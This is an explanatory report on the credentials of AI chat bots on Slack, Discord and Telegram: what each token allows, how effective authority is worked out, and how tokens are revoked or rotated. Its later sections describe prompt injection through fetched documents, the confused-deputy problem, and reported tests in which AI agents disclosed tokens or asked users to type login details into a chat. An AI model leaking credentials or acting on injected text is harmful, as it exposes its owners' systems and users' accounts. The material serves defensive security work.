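# Credentials and authority of AI bots on chat platforms: what each token grants and who can revoke it

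## The parts of a chat bot and the people who control them

A chat bot is a program that takes part in conversations on a messaging service through its own account. An AI bot passes people's messages to a large language model, which generates text in response to text, and posts the result as its reply. Many AI bots also act outside the conversation, such as by searching a document store or opening a ticket in a support system. These bots work in Slack and Microsoft Teams, which companies use for internal conversations; in Discord, which hosts online communities; and in Telegram, a messaging app with more than 10 million bots, according to Telegram's *Bots*.

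Each of these services must identify the program making each request, and the program proves its identity with a credential. In this report, a credential is any secret that lets its holder act as the bot, act for a user, change the bot's registration or impersonate the platform. One AI bot usually needs several credentials from several companies, and the people who can revoke them are often not the people who first notice a problem.

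### App, bot user, space, installation and host

Platforms use different words for the same things, so this report uses the following terms. An *app* is a bot's registration on a platform. It is a record and does not run any code. Discord requires an app for every bot and keeps the bot's credentials and settings in it. The *bot user* is the account under which the app appears and acts in conversations. A *space* is a Slack workspace, Discord server, Telegram group, Teams team or similar place. An *installation* is the admission of an app to one space, with whatever permissions the bot receives there. This last definition does not fit every case exactly, because Discord also lets people install an app to their own account, and Slack identifies an installation by a combination of organisation, workspace and user.

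A bot's program runs on a *host*, the machine or service that also stores its credentials. The host is usually separate from the chat platform. Telegram's bots, for example, are connected to their owner's server, which processes what users send. An administrator who removes a bot from a group therefore changes nothing on the host.

These parts are created one at a time, possibly by different people. In the order Discord recommends, a developer creates the app and then adds a bot user to it, which prompts Discord to generate a token. Someone then invites the bot to a server through a link that lists the permissions it requests, and the program connects after that.

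### One message from arrival to reply

When a member of a Slack channel asks the bot a question, Slack sends a record of the message to the bot's program, either at a web address the app owner has registered or over a connection the program keeps open. According to Slack's *The Events API*, the bot user receives only events it could see, such as messages in channels it belongs to. The record identifies the workspace, the app and the author of the message.

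Anyone can send requests to a public web address, so the program has to check that each one came from Slack. Slack gives each app a signing secret. For each request, Slack joins a version number, the time and the text of the request into one string, computes a keyed hash of that string (a short value that nobody can produce without the secret) and attaches the hash to the request. The program computes the hash itself and checks that the two match. It should also discard any request whose time is more than five minutes off, since an attacker might have recorded a genuine request and sent it again.

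Discord and Telegram verify requests differently. According to Discord's *Interactions Overview*, the program checks the signature on each web request against a public key, so it needs no secret for this step. Discord deliberately sends invalid signatures to test this check, and it removes the web address of any app that fails. On Telegram, the owner can choose a secret that Telegram includes in a header of every request, according to a third-party copy of the *setWebhook* reference.

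Slack resends a message up to three times if the bot doesn't acknowledge it within three seconds. A language model may well take longer than that to respond, which is one reason for the bot to acknowledge the message first, queue it and answer later.

In Slack's sample code, a bot responds when someone marks a message with a robot-face emoji. It fetches the message from Slack, posts a note that it is asking the AI, and sends the text to a model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bot reads the key for the model from its host's settings, and it posts the model's answer in the thread. It needs credentials from both Slack and Hugging Face, but a Slack administrator sees only the Slack credentials.

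When a bot has tools, the model's output may name a tool and the values to pass to it. The program then calls the tool with that tool's own token and returns the result to the model. The model never needs to see a token, because the program holds them all. This separation protects the tokens themselves but does little to protect what they give access to, because a person whose message influences the model's output can also influence what the program does with the tokens.

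Finally, the program calls Slack's posting method and presents its bot token. The bot token authenticates the program's calls to Slack, while the signing secret is used to verify that incoming requests came from Slack. A thief who has only the signing secret cannot post in Slack, but can send forged questions to the program, which will treat them as genuine and use its real tokens to process them.

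### Six parties with power over the bot

The platform company runs the service and can cut off any app on it. It has the most power over bots but is usually the least involved in their day-to-day use.

The *app owner* is the person or team that controls the app's registration and can reissue its secrets. On Telegram, whoever registered the bot through BotFather, Telegram's bot for managing bots, initially controls it. The *space administrator* can admit, restrict or remove the bot in one space. According to Discord, the permissions an administrator grants when adding a bot to a server apply only to that server.

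A user may also have authorised the app to act on their behalf, and can withdraw that consent without asking the administrator. The host's operator can read every credential stored there and stop the program, but the credentials stay valid after it stops. The model provider can reject the bot's model key, which prevents the bot from composing answers, but its platform tokens keep working.

In a small organisation, one employee may fill several of these roles. When a bot comes from an outside vendor, the roles are split between the vendor and the customer. The vendor is both app owner and operator of the host. Its database probably holds a token for every customer, because Slack's developer library for installing apps includes an interface for saving such installation data in the developer's own database. The customer's administrator can remove the bot but cannot inspect that database.

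### The kinds of credential

Slack's *Tokens* lists six current types of token, and chat bots also use other secrets. The kinds of secret below appear on multiple platforms, though few bots use all of them.

| Credential | What it lets its holder do |
|---|---|
| Bot token | Act as the bot user wherever the token is valid |
| Delegated token | Act on behalf of a named person, within what that person may do and has approved |
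| App-level token | Handle matters of the app as a whole, such as opening the connection over which Slack sends events |
| Client secret | Prove to the platform that a request for tokens comes from the app |
| Signing secret | Produce requests that the bot's program will accept as the platform's |
| Webhook URL | Post messages to a fixed destination, with no other token |
| Configuration token | Create apps and change their settings |
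| Model key | Send requests to a model provider at the account holder's expense |
| Tool token | Read or change data in a connected service, such as a document store |

Two of the names in the table are misleading. "Webhook" can mean an address to which a program posts messages, as in the table, or one at which the program receives them from the platform. The first kind of address is itself a secret, and Slack lists webhook URLs with tokens and secrets as things that developers must look after. Slack ties a configuration token to a person and a workspace, although the name suggests that it belongs to one app. The token can manage any of that person's apps in that workspace, so it may never appear on the bot's host or in the settings of the bot under review.

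Identifiers such as the client ID do not belong in the table. An app's installation link shows its client ID to everyone who follows it.

### Bearer tokens and the OAuth exchange

Most tokens on chat platforms are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The program normally sends the token in a request header, after the word "Bearer", and the server carries out the request if the token is valid and grants enough access. A copy of the token in a chat message or a code repository therefore works as well as the original. Telegram states that everyone who has a bot's token has full control of the bot.

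Tokens can also be copied by accident. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in URLs because servers are very likely to log them. But Telegram puts the bot token in the URL of every API call, and an older answer on its help page suggests using the token as the secret part of the URL where a program receives messages. The logs on a Telegram bot's host may therefore deserve the same protection as its credentials file.

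A program can obtain a token in two main ways. The app owner may copy it from the platform, as with bot tokens on Discord and Telegram, or the program may receive it through OAuth, a standard procedure by which a person grants an application limited access. The standard's core document, Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), describes the practice OAuth was meant to replace, in which people gave outside applications their passwords. The application then had far more access than it needed, and the only way to revoke that access was to change the password, which locked out every other application too. Under OAuth, each application receives its own credential, with a set scope (the named class of actions it may request) and a set duration.

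Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* describes how an app gets an access token. The app sends a person to a page on Slack's site, along with its client ID and the scopes it is requesting. Because the person signs in there, the app never receives their password. Once they approve the request, Slack sends their browser back to an address that belongs to the app, with a code that expires after ten minutes. The app then sends the code and its client secret directly to Slack and receives the token.

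Slack sends the access token directly to the program rather than through the person's browser, where others might see it. The code does pass through the browser, but it is useless without the client secret.

One approval can grant both a bot token and a delegated token if the app asked for both. Which token the app uses determines whether it acts under the bot's name or the person's, but the difference is easy to miss on a consent screen.

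If access tokens expire, the platform may also issue a *refresh token*, which the program sends only to the server that issues tokens, in exchange for a new access token. In Jones and Hardt's example, the access token lasts one hour. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but they help much less if the refresh token and the client secret are stored in the same file. On Slack, ordinary access tokens expire only if the app owner has turned on rotation; otherwise they last until someone revokes them.

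### Revoke, rotate, uninstall, suspend, delete

Someone who reports having "removed the bot" may have done any of five things.

To *revoke* a credential is to make it stop working before it expires. Under the standard, the server should then answer requests that carry the token with the same error it gives for an expired token. Revocation applies to one credential, and the bot's others may remain valid.

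*Rotating* a credential means replacing it with a new one and retiring the old one, though not necessarily at the same time. When an app owner regenerates a Slack client secret, the previous secret remains valid for 24 hours unless someone revokes it manually. This gives the owner time to update the program. After a leak, however, a thief could also use the old secret during those 24 hours, so the owner should revoke it immediately and accept that new sign-ins may fail until the program has the new one.

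*Uninstalling* an app removes it from one space but not from any others. On Slack, fully uninstalling an app also revokes its tokens for that workspace, and revoking the bot token removes the bot user from the workspace. On other platforms, removing an app from a space may not revoke its token.

To *suspend* a bot is to halt it temporarily while keeping its registration and installations in place. Slack does something close to this automatically when more than 95 per cent of deliveries to an app fail within 60 minutes. It disables the app's event subscriptions and emails the owner, who can switch them on again. Apps that receive fewer than 1,000 events an hour are exempt. Disabling the subscriptions stops new messages from reaching the program but does not in itself revoke the bot token, so the program can presumably still post.

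The app owner can *delete* an app, which removes the registration that all its installations depend on. Deleting the program from its host does not revoke its credentials, so any copy stored elsewhere still works. Deleting a Slack app also does not cancel a model key, because another company issued the key.

### An example assistant

Larkfield is an invented firm of about twenty people that sells booking software to small hotels. Its support assistant answers staff in a Slack workspace and customers in a Discord server and a Telegram group. A single program on a rented server handles all three. It sends questions to a hosted language model, reads the firm's document store and opens tickets in its support system. A staff developer registered the Slack and Discord apps and maintains the server, while a contractor who has since left registered the Telegram bot from a personal account. The office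 manager administers the Slack workspace, and a volunteer customer runs the Discord server. The document store token is delegated and acts for the head of support, who approved it on a consent screen. One file on the server holds the three bot tokens, Slack's signing secret, the secret that Telegram repeats in its requests, the language model key and the tokens for the document store and support system. Anyone who can open the developer's account can get the client secrets of the Slack and Discord apps, which are not in that file.

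## How to work out what a token allows

A list of scopes shows what a token may be used to request, but many of those requests can still fail. Larkfield's assistant could hold Slack's `chat:write` scope, which covers posting messages, and still be unable to post in #releases, where staff announce new releases. A reviewer therefore needs to know the token's *effective authority*, the set of actions that succeed when someone presents it. An action includes its target, so posting in #releases and posting in #support are separate actions, and a token may allow only one of them.

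### Five conditions for an action

For an action to succeed, the token must be valid and its scope must cover the action. The bot user, or the person a delegated token represents, must have permission to do it in that place. The same account must belong to the channel or space if the action requires membership. Finally, the administrators' policies must allow it. Each condition lets through a set of actions, and effective authority is the intersection of the five sets:

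*E = V ∩ S ∩ P ∩ M ∩ A*

*V* contains every action while the token is valid and none afterwards. *S* contains the actions within the token's scope, and *P* contains those the account has permission to perform. *M* contains the actions for which the account has the necessary membership, along with any that need none. *A* contains the actions that administrator policy allows. *E* contains only the actions found in all five sets, so adding an action to one set brings it into *E* only if the other four already contain it.

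*E* can change even if nobody changes the token. If a staff member adds the assistant to a private channel, *M* grows, and a scope that the office manager approved a year ago may now cover that channel's messages. A written record of a token's authority should therefore be dated.

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses a shorter version of this formula for delegated tokens, with one set for what the user may do and another for what the application may do. In its example, an administrator lets an application update every profile in the company. An ordinary employee who runs the application still can't change a colleague's profile, because the employee's own permissions don't allow it.

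### One message, blocked in five ways

Suppose Larkfield's assistant tries to post a notice in #releases with its bot token. The errors below come from the reference page for Slack's *chat.postMessage method*. In each row, one condition fails and the other four hold.

| Condition that fails | What has happened | Slack's error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token | Rotation is on and the program is using an old token | `token_expired` |
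| Scope | The token lacks `chat:write` | `missing_scope` |
| Permission | #releases is a read-only channel | `restricted_action_read_only_channel` |
| Membership | Nobody has added the assistant to #releases | `not_in_channel` or `no_permission` |
| Policy | A workspace preference prevents the assistant from posting | `restricted_action` |

In practice, several conditions may fail at once, so a developer who fixes a missing scope may find that the next attempt fails for lack of membership. Some errors have little to do with authority. Slack generally limits an app to one message per second in a channel, and a program that exceeds the limit only has to wait. Slack returns the error `invalid_auth` both for an invalid token and for a request from a network address that isn't allowed, so a token that fails on a reviewer's laptop may work on the bot's host.

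Some actions don't require an app to be a member of the channel. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* describes an additional scope that lets an app post in public channels it has not joined. Slack's workflow tokens can also let an app view a private channel through a user's access. Discord determines permissions from server-wide roles and exceptions for individual channels.

The scope condition is easy to get wrong on Slack because scopes accumulate. If someone installs an app with one set of scopes and later reinstalls it with another, Slack gives the token both sets. The only way to remove a scope from a token is to revoke the token, so if a developer deletes a scope from the app's settings, the existing token still has it. A token may also have fewer scopes than the settings page shows, because developers can mark some as optional and users can decline those. Slack lists a token's actual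 scopes in the `x-oauth-scopes` header of every response, which makes that header better evidence than the settings page.

### Reach, attribution and escalation

Two tokens with identical scopes can differ greatly in the damage they could do. Three further measures account for much of the difference.

*Reach* is the number of spaces and accounts that one credential opens. Microsoft's `Files.Read.All` permission comes in two forms with different reach. As a delegated permission, it lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can open. As an application permission, which involves no user, it lets the application read any file in the organisation.

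On Slack, a large company can install an app once for its whole organisation. According to Slack's *Managing organization-ready apps*, the app then has a single token for multiple workspaces, which the organisation's administrators choose. Slack says such an app has no more privileges than one installed in a single workspace. That is true of the kinds of action it can take, but anyone who steals the token gets into every workspace the administrators chose. Some apps can also reach data outside those workspaces. Slack's *Manage apps in an Enterprise organization* notes that apps using certain administrative interfaces can reach the data they need across the organisation without anyone adding them to a workspace.

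*Attribution* is the name under which an action appears. On Slack, it depends on whether the app uses a bot token or a user token. A reviewer has to check the token type, because the scope no longer shows the difference. Slack's *chat:write scope* explains that `chat:write` replaced the separate scopes for posting as a user and posting as a bot.

An app with the scope `chat:write.customize` can also change the name and picture on a message, so it appears to come from someone in the conversation. Slack tells developers to do this only with that person's permission and in response to something that person did, but the scope allows it without either. In Slack's sample response, a message under the name "ecto1" still carries the bot's ID, so an investigator could check the record instead of relying on the displayed name. The app cannot use Slack's usual deletion method to delete a message it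 has posted under another user's identity.

At Larkfield, attribution matters most in the document store. The assistant reads documents with the head of support's token, so if a customer asks a question on Discord at three in the morning, the store's log may well show the head of support opening files at that hour.

*Escalation* is the ability to use a credential to gain more authority by creating credentials, changing scopes or assigning roles. Slack's configuration tokens rank high on this measure because each covers all of one person's apps in a workspace. Slack's *Configuring apps with app manifests* describes how the holder can delete an app or edit its manifest, the file that sets out its configuration. The token expires after 12 hours but comes with a refresh token. An update replaces the entire previous configuration, according to Slack's *Update an app from an app manifest*. A thief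 could therefore change the address to which Slack sends the app's messages, even though the token itself can't read any channels.

When a manifest change adds scopes to an installed Slack app, a workspace owner or app manager must review and approve them before the app can receive them. Any member can then complete the update, so the protection depends on how carefully the owner or manager reviews the new scopes.

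Discord limits escalation differently. A bot that can manage roles can edit only roles below its own highest one, and it can add only permissions that it has itself. But whether it can give someone an existing role depends only on that role's position. A bot could apparently give an accomplice a lower role that has permissions the bot lacks, so a reviewer should check what the roles below the bot's allow.

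Credentials can also allow more together than they do separately, as a client secret and a refresh token do. It makes sense to work out what all the credentials in one file or account allow together, since a thief is likely to take all of them.

### Three credentials that test the definition

A signing secret can't be used to call any Slack method, so its effective authority under the formula is empty, even though its holder can send the bot forged questions. Forging them takes no special skill, since Slack's own developer library includes a function that computes a valid signature. The signed text also includes the supposed sender's identity, so the forger can claim to be anyone in the workspace. The sample request in Slack's verification guide, for example, contains a user ID and user name. A list of approved senders doesn't stop a forger who uses the identity of someone on the list.

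The secret grants authority indirectly. Someone who uses it to forge a request can get the program to do whatever it would do for the person they claim to be, unless other checks stop them. For example, if the host also requires Slack's client certificate on each connection, as Slack allows, a forged signature isn't enough.

A webhook URL looks like an ordinary link, but anyone who has it can use it to post messages. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* describes a URL that posts to one channel under the app's usual name and icon. The holder can't change the channel, name or icon, or delete messages after posting them. Svix, a company that sells webhook software, says the holder also can't read messages or list channels. Administrators can still block the post, and Slack rejects a message to a restricted #general channel if the webhook's creator isn't authorised to post there.

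The URL only allows posting to one channel and can't be used to gain further permissions, but a false announcement under a familiar app's name could still do harm. If an AI bot in the same channel responds to posts from other apps, the holder of the URL can also ask it questions. The bot might then read information that the URL gives no access to and post the answer.

The last case is a read-only token in a channel where people paste passwords. The formula correctly gives its authority on Slack as reading that channel, but the holder can use each password to enter another system, with whatever effective authority that password carries there. "Read-only" describes the actions a token permits, not how sensitive the material is. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes an AI agent that asked its user to type login details into a Telegram chat, where Telegram and anyone else with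 access to the chat could see them. The structured data that programs can attach to Slack messages is less visible but also needs checking, because every app and user in the workspace can read it.

### The confused deputy

The formula also leaves out the person giving the bot instructions. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is a well-known account of this problem in computer security. It tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

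Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

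Hardy considers having the compiler refuse that particular file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more might be added. The compiler could refuse the whole directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to a file in it. Hardy attributes the underlying problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, with no way to indicate which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

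Hardy's preferred solution was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing records only if the customer already had one.

An AI bot is in much the same position as the compiler. When a customer on Larkfield's Discord server asks about refunds, the bot searches the document store with the head of support's token. The store checks her permissions, not the customer's. A delegated token allows only what both the application and the person who approved it may do, so this limit protects the firm from the person asking only if that person also approved the token. Staff could each approve their own token, but customers couldn't, because they have no accounts in the store.

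Anyone who can instruct the bot can therefore use some of its authority. How much depends on the functions that the program offers to the model. If the document store token can delete files but the program offers only a search function, the customer cannot get a file deleted through that function, although a thief with the token could delete it directly. A careful review should record what someone could do by instructing the bot and what they could do by stealing its token.

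### When text acts as an instruction

The program that runs an AI bot combines the owner's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has fetched into one text for the model. A sentence in one of those documents can then affect the model's output as an instruction would, which is called *prompt injection*. Someone who can edit a document that the bot fetches, or post in a channel that it summarises, can therefore sometimes use the bot's authority without sending it a message.

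In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can completely prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends judging the possible impact as if the attacker had direct access to the tools the model can use.

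This goes further than Hardy's case, where Tymshare's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, so a better operating system could have treated the two differently. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, relate freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted actions. A bot that lets a model choose its actions after reading untrusted text lacks that property unless ordinary code restricts the choice.

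### Whether the model's refusals count

Judging a bot only by what its tokens permit can overstate the danger, because its model may refuse to reveal secrets or carry out requests that look harmful. Kirk and Daly tested agents built on several models through OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can control from chat apps, and some of the agents recognised risky requests and refused them.

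In other tests, agents gave credentials away. One disclosed a token, then immediately warned its user that this was a security risk. Another, running on a model without the usual safeguards, revealed its stored credentials during a routine task without being asked. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells products for controlling this kind of access. They describe individual tests without giving failure rates, so their results can't show how often refusals fail, but even a few failures mean that an owner can't count on an agent to refuse.

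A model's refusals affect how likely misuse is, so an owner can reasonably count them when estimating risk. They don't change effective authority, which is what the credential permits if the model fails to refuse. If the owner switches to another model, the tokens still allow exactly what they did before. A model also has little reason to refuse some harmful requests, since a request for a price list looks the same whether it comes from a colleague or from someone using a colleague's account. And a thief who has copied a token sends requests straight to the platform, bypassing the model.

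## Slack: bot, user, app-level and configuration tokens

A Slack bot and its developer may use nine kinds of credential between them, and removing the bot from a workspace disables only some of these credentials. In the table below, "app owner" includes every collaborator, meaning anyone with access to the app's settings.

| Credential | Prefix | Identity and authority | Lifetime | Who can revoke it |
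|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot token | `xoxb-` | The bot user, within its bot scopes | No expiry unless rotation is on | Anyone who holds it, the app owner, anyone who may remove the app |
| User token | `xoxp-` | A named member, within that person's access and the approved scopes | No expiry unless rotation is on | The same people; it also ends when the member's account does |
| App-level token | `xapp-` | The app across all its installations, for connections and similar matters | No expiry unless rotation is on | The app owner |
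| Workflow token | `xwfp-` | The bot user during one workflow step, sometimes with extra visibility | At most 15 minutes | Slack, automatically |
| Configuration token | `xoxe.xoxp-` | One person, managing their apps in one workspace | 12 hours, renewable | That person, or anyone who holds it |
| Service token | `xoxp-` | One person, using Slack's command-line tool | No expiry | Anyone who holds it |
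| Client secret | None | The app, when it asks Slack for tokens | Until replaced | The app owner |
| Signing secret | None | Slack, in requests to the bot's program | Until replaced | The app owner |
| Incoming webhook | None (a URL) | The app, posting to one channel | Until removed | The app owner, or Slack if it finds the URL in public |

A token's prefix doesn't always identify its type. Slack puts `xoxe.` in front of tokens that rotate, so a rotating user token begins with `xoxe.xoxp-`, but configuration tokens begin the same way. Service tokens share `xoxp-` with ordinary user tokens, as an example in Slack's command reference shows. A reviewer who finds one of these strings in a file can't tell from the prefix whether the token is used to read messages or deploy apps.

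### One scope, two identities

Suppose Larkfield's program posts "Refunds take five days" in #support. The message appears under the assistant's name if the program uses a bot token with `chat:write`, but under the head of support's name if it uses her user token with the same scope. Slack treats a message posted with her token as her own action. The developer assigns the scope to either token type in the app's manifest (Ussery, 2026, *Bot and user tokens explained*), and an app can request both types.

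Bot and user tokens differ even more in what they can read. With a bot token, an app receives events from the channels that someone has added the bot to. A user token lets the app see what the person who approved it can see, including private channels and direct messages, within the scopes they approved. With `channels:history`, for example, a user token can read any public channel. The same list of scopes therefore exposes more when a director approves it than when a new employee does.

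Slack issues a user token for the person who installs the app and for each person who later authorises it. So an app that 200 people have authorised may hold 200 user tokens and one bot token, and anyone who copies its database gets all of them.

AI agents tend to ask for more user scopes than older bots did. Slack tells administrators to expect requests to read and write files, profiles and direct messages, and advises extra care with `files:read`, because files in Slack often contain data from other, more restricted systems. It also recommends reviewing administrative scopes very closely, since they can change the organisation's configuration. Many agents hold the `assistant:write` scope, but agents that don't need to be visible in Slack can work without it, so searching for that scope won't find every agent.

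A developer who starts with a bot token can add user scopes later. Starting with a user token and adding bot scopes later is harder, according to Ussery, because every user has to authorise the app again.

Legacy bot tokens carry a single scope, `bot`, that covers many permissions, and legacy custom integration tokens can do everything their creator could. Slack plans to end support for classic apps in November 2026. Until then, a workspace may still contain tokens whose authority modern scopes don't describe.

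### Workflow tokens and borrowed visibility

A workflow is a series of automated steps that someone starts in Slack. When a step runs a developer's code, Slack gives that code a workflow token with the scopes in the app's manifest, according to Slack's *Following security best practices*. The token can't be refreshed, and it expires when the step succeeds or fails or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first.

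Although the token represents the bot user, it can sometimes open a private channel that the bot hasn't joined. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility" because the workflow temporarily uses the access of the person who started it. That person must belong to the channel, and the channel must be either where the workflow started or one the person selected in the workflow's channel picker.

If a Larkfield manager starts a summary workflow in the private channel #salaries, the workflow can access #salaries even if the assistant has never joined it. If she starts the same workflow in #support and selects no other channel, it can't access #salaries, although she belongs to both channels. An instruction hidden in a #support message therefore couldn't give the workflow access to #salaries through her membership.

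The bot borrows only the manager's access to channels. It can't post as the manager without a user scope, and organisation policies still apply. But a list of the channels the bot has joined won't include everything its workflows can access.

### Credentials for the app and its developers

An app-level token represents the app in every organisation that has installed it. If the token has the `connections:write` scope, a program can use it to open a Socket Mode connection, over which Slack sends events. Slack lets an app open additional connections for redundancy, so a thief with the token could presumably open one too and receive some of the messages meant for the bot. An administrator who removes the app from one workspace stops events from that workspace, but the token still represents the app everywhere else.

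Configuration tokens are easier to renew than rotating bot tokens, which require the app's client secret as well as a refresh token. Slack lists the refresh token as the only required argument for renewing a configuration token, so a thief who copies that one string could keep the ability to change a developer's apps. GitGuardian's *Slack Configuration Refresh Token* lists two ways to revoke these tokens: through Slack's page for managing them or with the `auth.revoke` method. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, reports finding 0.43 refresh tokens of this kind per million commits (saved changes to code), so such leaks are rare but do occur.

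A service token lets an automated system run Slack's command-line tool without a person signing in, usually to test or deploy an app. The developer gets one by running a command, pasting the resulting text into Slack and copying a code back to the tool. Slack doesn't save the token in the tool's usual credentials file, so the developer has to store it elsewhere. The command for revoking a service token takes the token as input, so a developer who has lost the only copy can't revoke it that way.

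Revoking every token leaves the client secret and signing secret in place, because they aren't tokens. The app owner replaces the client secret with the "Change secret" button and the signing secret with a "Regenerate" button. Slack has also displayed an older verification token beside the signing secret, but now advises against using it. Slack includes the verification token in each request, so anyone who sees one request can copy the token into a forged one. Replacing the signing secret does little to protect a program that still checks only the verification token.

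An incoming webhook belongs to one user and one channel. Apps can create webhooks during installation by requesting the `incoming-webhook` scope, and Slack then returns the URL in the same response as the access token. An app with many customers may have a webhook for each. The owner can revoke a webhook by deleting it from the app's list of webhook URLs, as described in GitLab's *Exposure of confidential secret or token Slack webhook*. Slack also searches for leaked webhook URLs and revokes those it finds.

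### Rotation

If the app owner turns on rotation, bot and user tokens expire after 12 hours instead of lasting indefinitely, and the program must keep renewing them. The owner can't turn rotation off later, so Slack's *Using token rotation* recommends testing the program in a development environment first.

The program first sends Slack its existing token, client ID and client secret. Slack returns a refresh token and an access token that expires in 12 hours. Before the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token with the same client ID and secret and receives a new pair of tokens. The program has to save the new refresh token each time, because the old one stops working after a short grace period.

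The original long-lived token remains valid until the program first refreshes the new credentials, so turning on rotation after a leak does not immediately disable the leaked copy. Slack advises against revoking the original token during the switch because users would have to reinstall the program. It suggests calling its `auth.test` method to confirm that the original no longer works. After a known leak, though, reinstalling may well be better than leaving the leaked token valid.

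Refreshing doesn't immediately invalidate the current access token. If Slack issues a token at 09:00 and someone copies it at 09:30, the copy can work until 21:00, even if the program refreshes at 10:00. Slack allows two active tokens at once and revokes the oldest when a refresh would create a third. The owner can end the thief's access sooner by calling `auth.revoke` on the copied token.

Each refresh token works only once, so if a thief also has the refresh token and client secret, either the thief or the real program will soon fail to renew the access token. An unexplained renewal failure can be a sign of theft, but a program that doesn't save its new refresh token fails the same way.

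In the second half of 2026, Slack extended rotation to app-level tokens. Slack added the setting to its command-line tool in version 4.9.0. The rules are similar, with 12-hour access tokens and single-use refresh tokens. Up to two access tokens can be live at once, so a program can renew its token without interrupting an open connection. Slack shows the values only at creation, so an owner who loses them has to create another token.

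Turning on token rotation affects only app-level tokens that the owner creates afterwards. Older tokens keep working without an expiry date, so the settings page may show that rotation is on while the bot still uses a token from the previous year.

### IP allowlists

An app owner can also have Slack accept the app's tokens only from particular IP addresses. The list can contain up to ten entries, each a single address or a range, but it can't include IPv6 addresses.

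This suits Larkfield, whose program runs on one rented server. If the server has a fixed address, the developer can list it, and a thief who copies the bot token can't use the token from another machine. A server whose address changes often may need a wide range instead. An entry ending in /24 allows 256 addresses, some of which may belong to other customers of the same hosting company.

The allowlist covers Slack's main API and its user-management API, but not incoming webhooks. It also doesn't stop anyone who can run commands on the listed server or influence the bot through its messages.

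An allowlist can block an emergency revocation. Someone who tries to revoke a leaked token from a laptop may receive the error `invalid_auth`, because `auth.revoke` is subject to the same address check. An incident plan should therefore include either the machine to use or a link to the app's settings page.

### Scope changes after installation

When a developer adds a scope to the app's settings, existing tokens don't gain it. In an ordinary installation, someone has to approve the app again, because the scopes are part of the link that begins the approval, according to Slack's *Installing with OAuth*.

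By default, any member can install an app, although some scopes need an administrator or owner. If a workspace owner has turned on app approval, members may need to request the app again. The request goes to the workspace owners and to app managers, who are members an owner has appointed to handle apps. They see the app's name, the requester and the scopes.

Suppose Larkfield has app approval turned on and the developer adds `files:read`. The office manager can approve the scope or restrict the new version. According to Slack, if she restricts it, nobody can install the update, but staff can keep using the existing version. The bot therefore keeps its previous authority, and to stop it she has to remove it separately.

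The developer can mark `files:read` as optional, which lets the approver approve the app without it. Members who install the app can then choose only from the optional scopes the approver allowed. The approver can't leave out required scopes, because approving the app grants all of them.

Workspace owners can automate these decisions with rules based on an app's scopes, source or ID. Slack evaluates the rules in order, so a broad rule near the top that approves all internal apps could let through a scope that a later rule would have held for review.

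A developer who wants new scopes for an app in the Slack Marketplace, Slack's public directory, must also submit the app to Slack for another review. The published version doesn't change during the review. Replacing a client secret or signing secret needs no review, so the developer can do it immediately after a leak.

### Ways to withdraw access

The actions below go by similar names but end different things.

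| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call `auth.revoke` | Anyone who holds the token | That token | The installation and the app's other tokens |
| Revoke a member's authorisation | People who can manage the app in the workspace | That member's user token | The bot token and other members' tokens |
| Remove the app from a workspace | Any full member, or only owners and app managers if approval is on | All tokens for that installation | Installations elsewhere and the app's own secrets |
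| Uninstall an organisation-level app | Organisation owners and administrators, integrations administrators | The app in every workspace of the organisation | The app's registration |
| Click "Revoke all tokens" | The app owner | All of the app's tokens | The registration, client secret and signing secret |
| Restrict the app | App managers, or administrators at organisation level | New installations | Existing installations |

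`auth.revoke` requires no scope, according to Slack's *auth.revoke method*. Anyone who obtains Larkfield's bot token, for example from a public repository, can therefore revoke it without an account in the workspace, whether to protect Larkfield or to cause an outage. The method also has a test mode that lets an owner try the call without revoking the token.

Revoking a bot token this way deactivates the bot user and removes it from its channels, but doesn't uninstall the app. The owner can get a new token through OAuth or, for a single-workspace app, from the app's settings. Someone will probably have to add the bot back to its channels, which takes longest for private channels because a member of each one has to do it.

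Without token rotation, revoking a token usually cancels the authorisation behind it, and the user or team has to reinstall the app. With rotation, `auth.revoke` ends a single token and leaves the installation unchanged, so Slack still delivers events to the program and the owner can generate new tokens. An administrator who wants the program to stop receiving messages should therefore uninstall the app. Slack's two pages don't make clear whether the bot user of a rotating app also loses its channel memberships, so an owner who needs to know should test it in a spare workspace.

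Uninstalling through Slack's `apps.uninstall` method has the same effect with or without rotation. Slack says this can't be undone and advises exporting the app's configuration and data first. Uninstalling also doesn't recover messages the program has already copied. *Your app, their data* (Ussery, 2026), another article for developers, recommends deleting stored tokens as soon as a user uninstalls the app and keeping message data only while a feature needs it. A customer generally has to rely on the vendor to do both.

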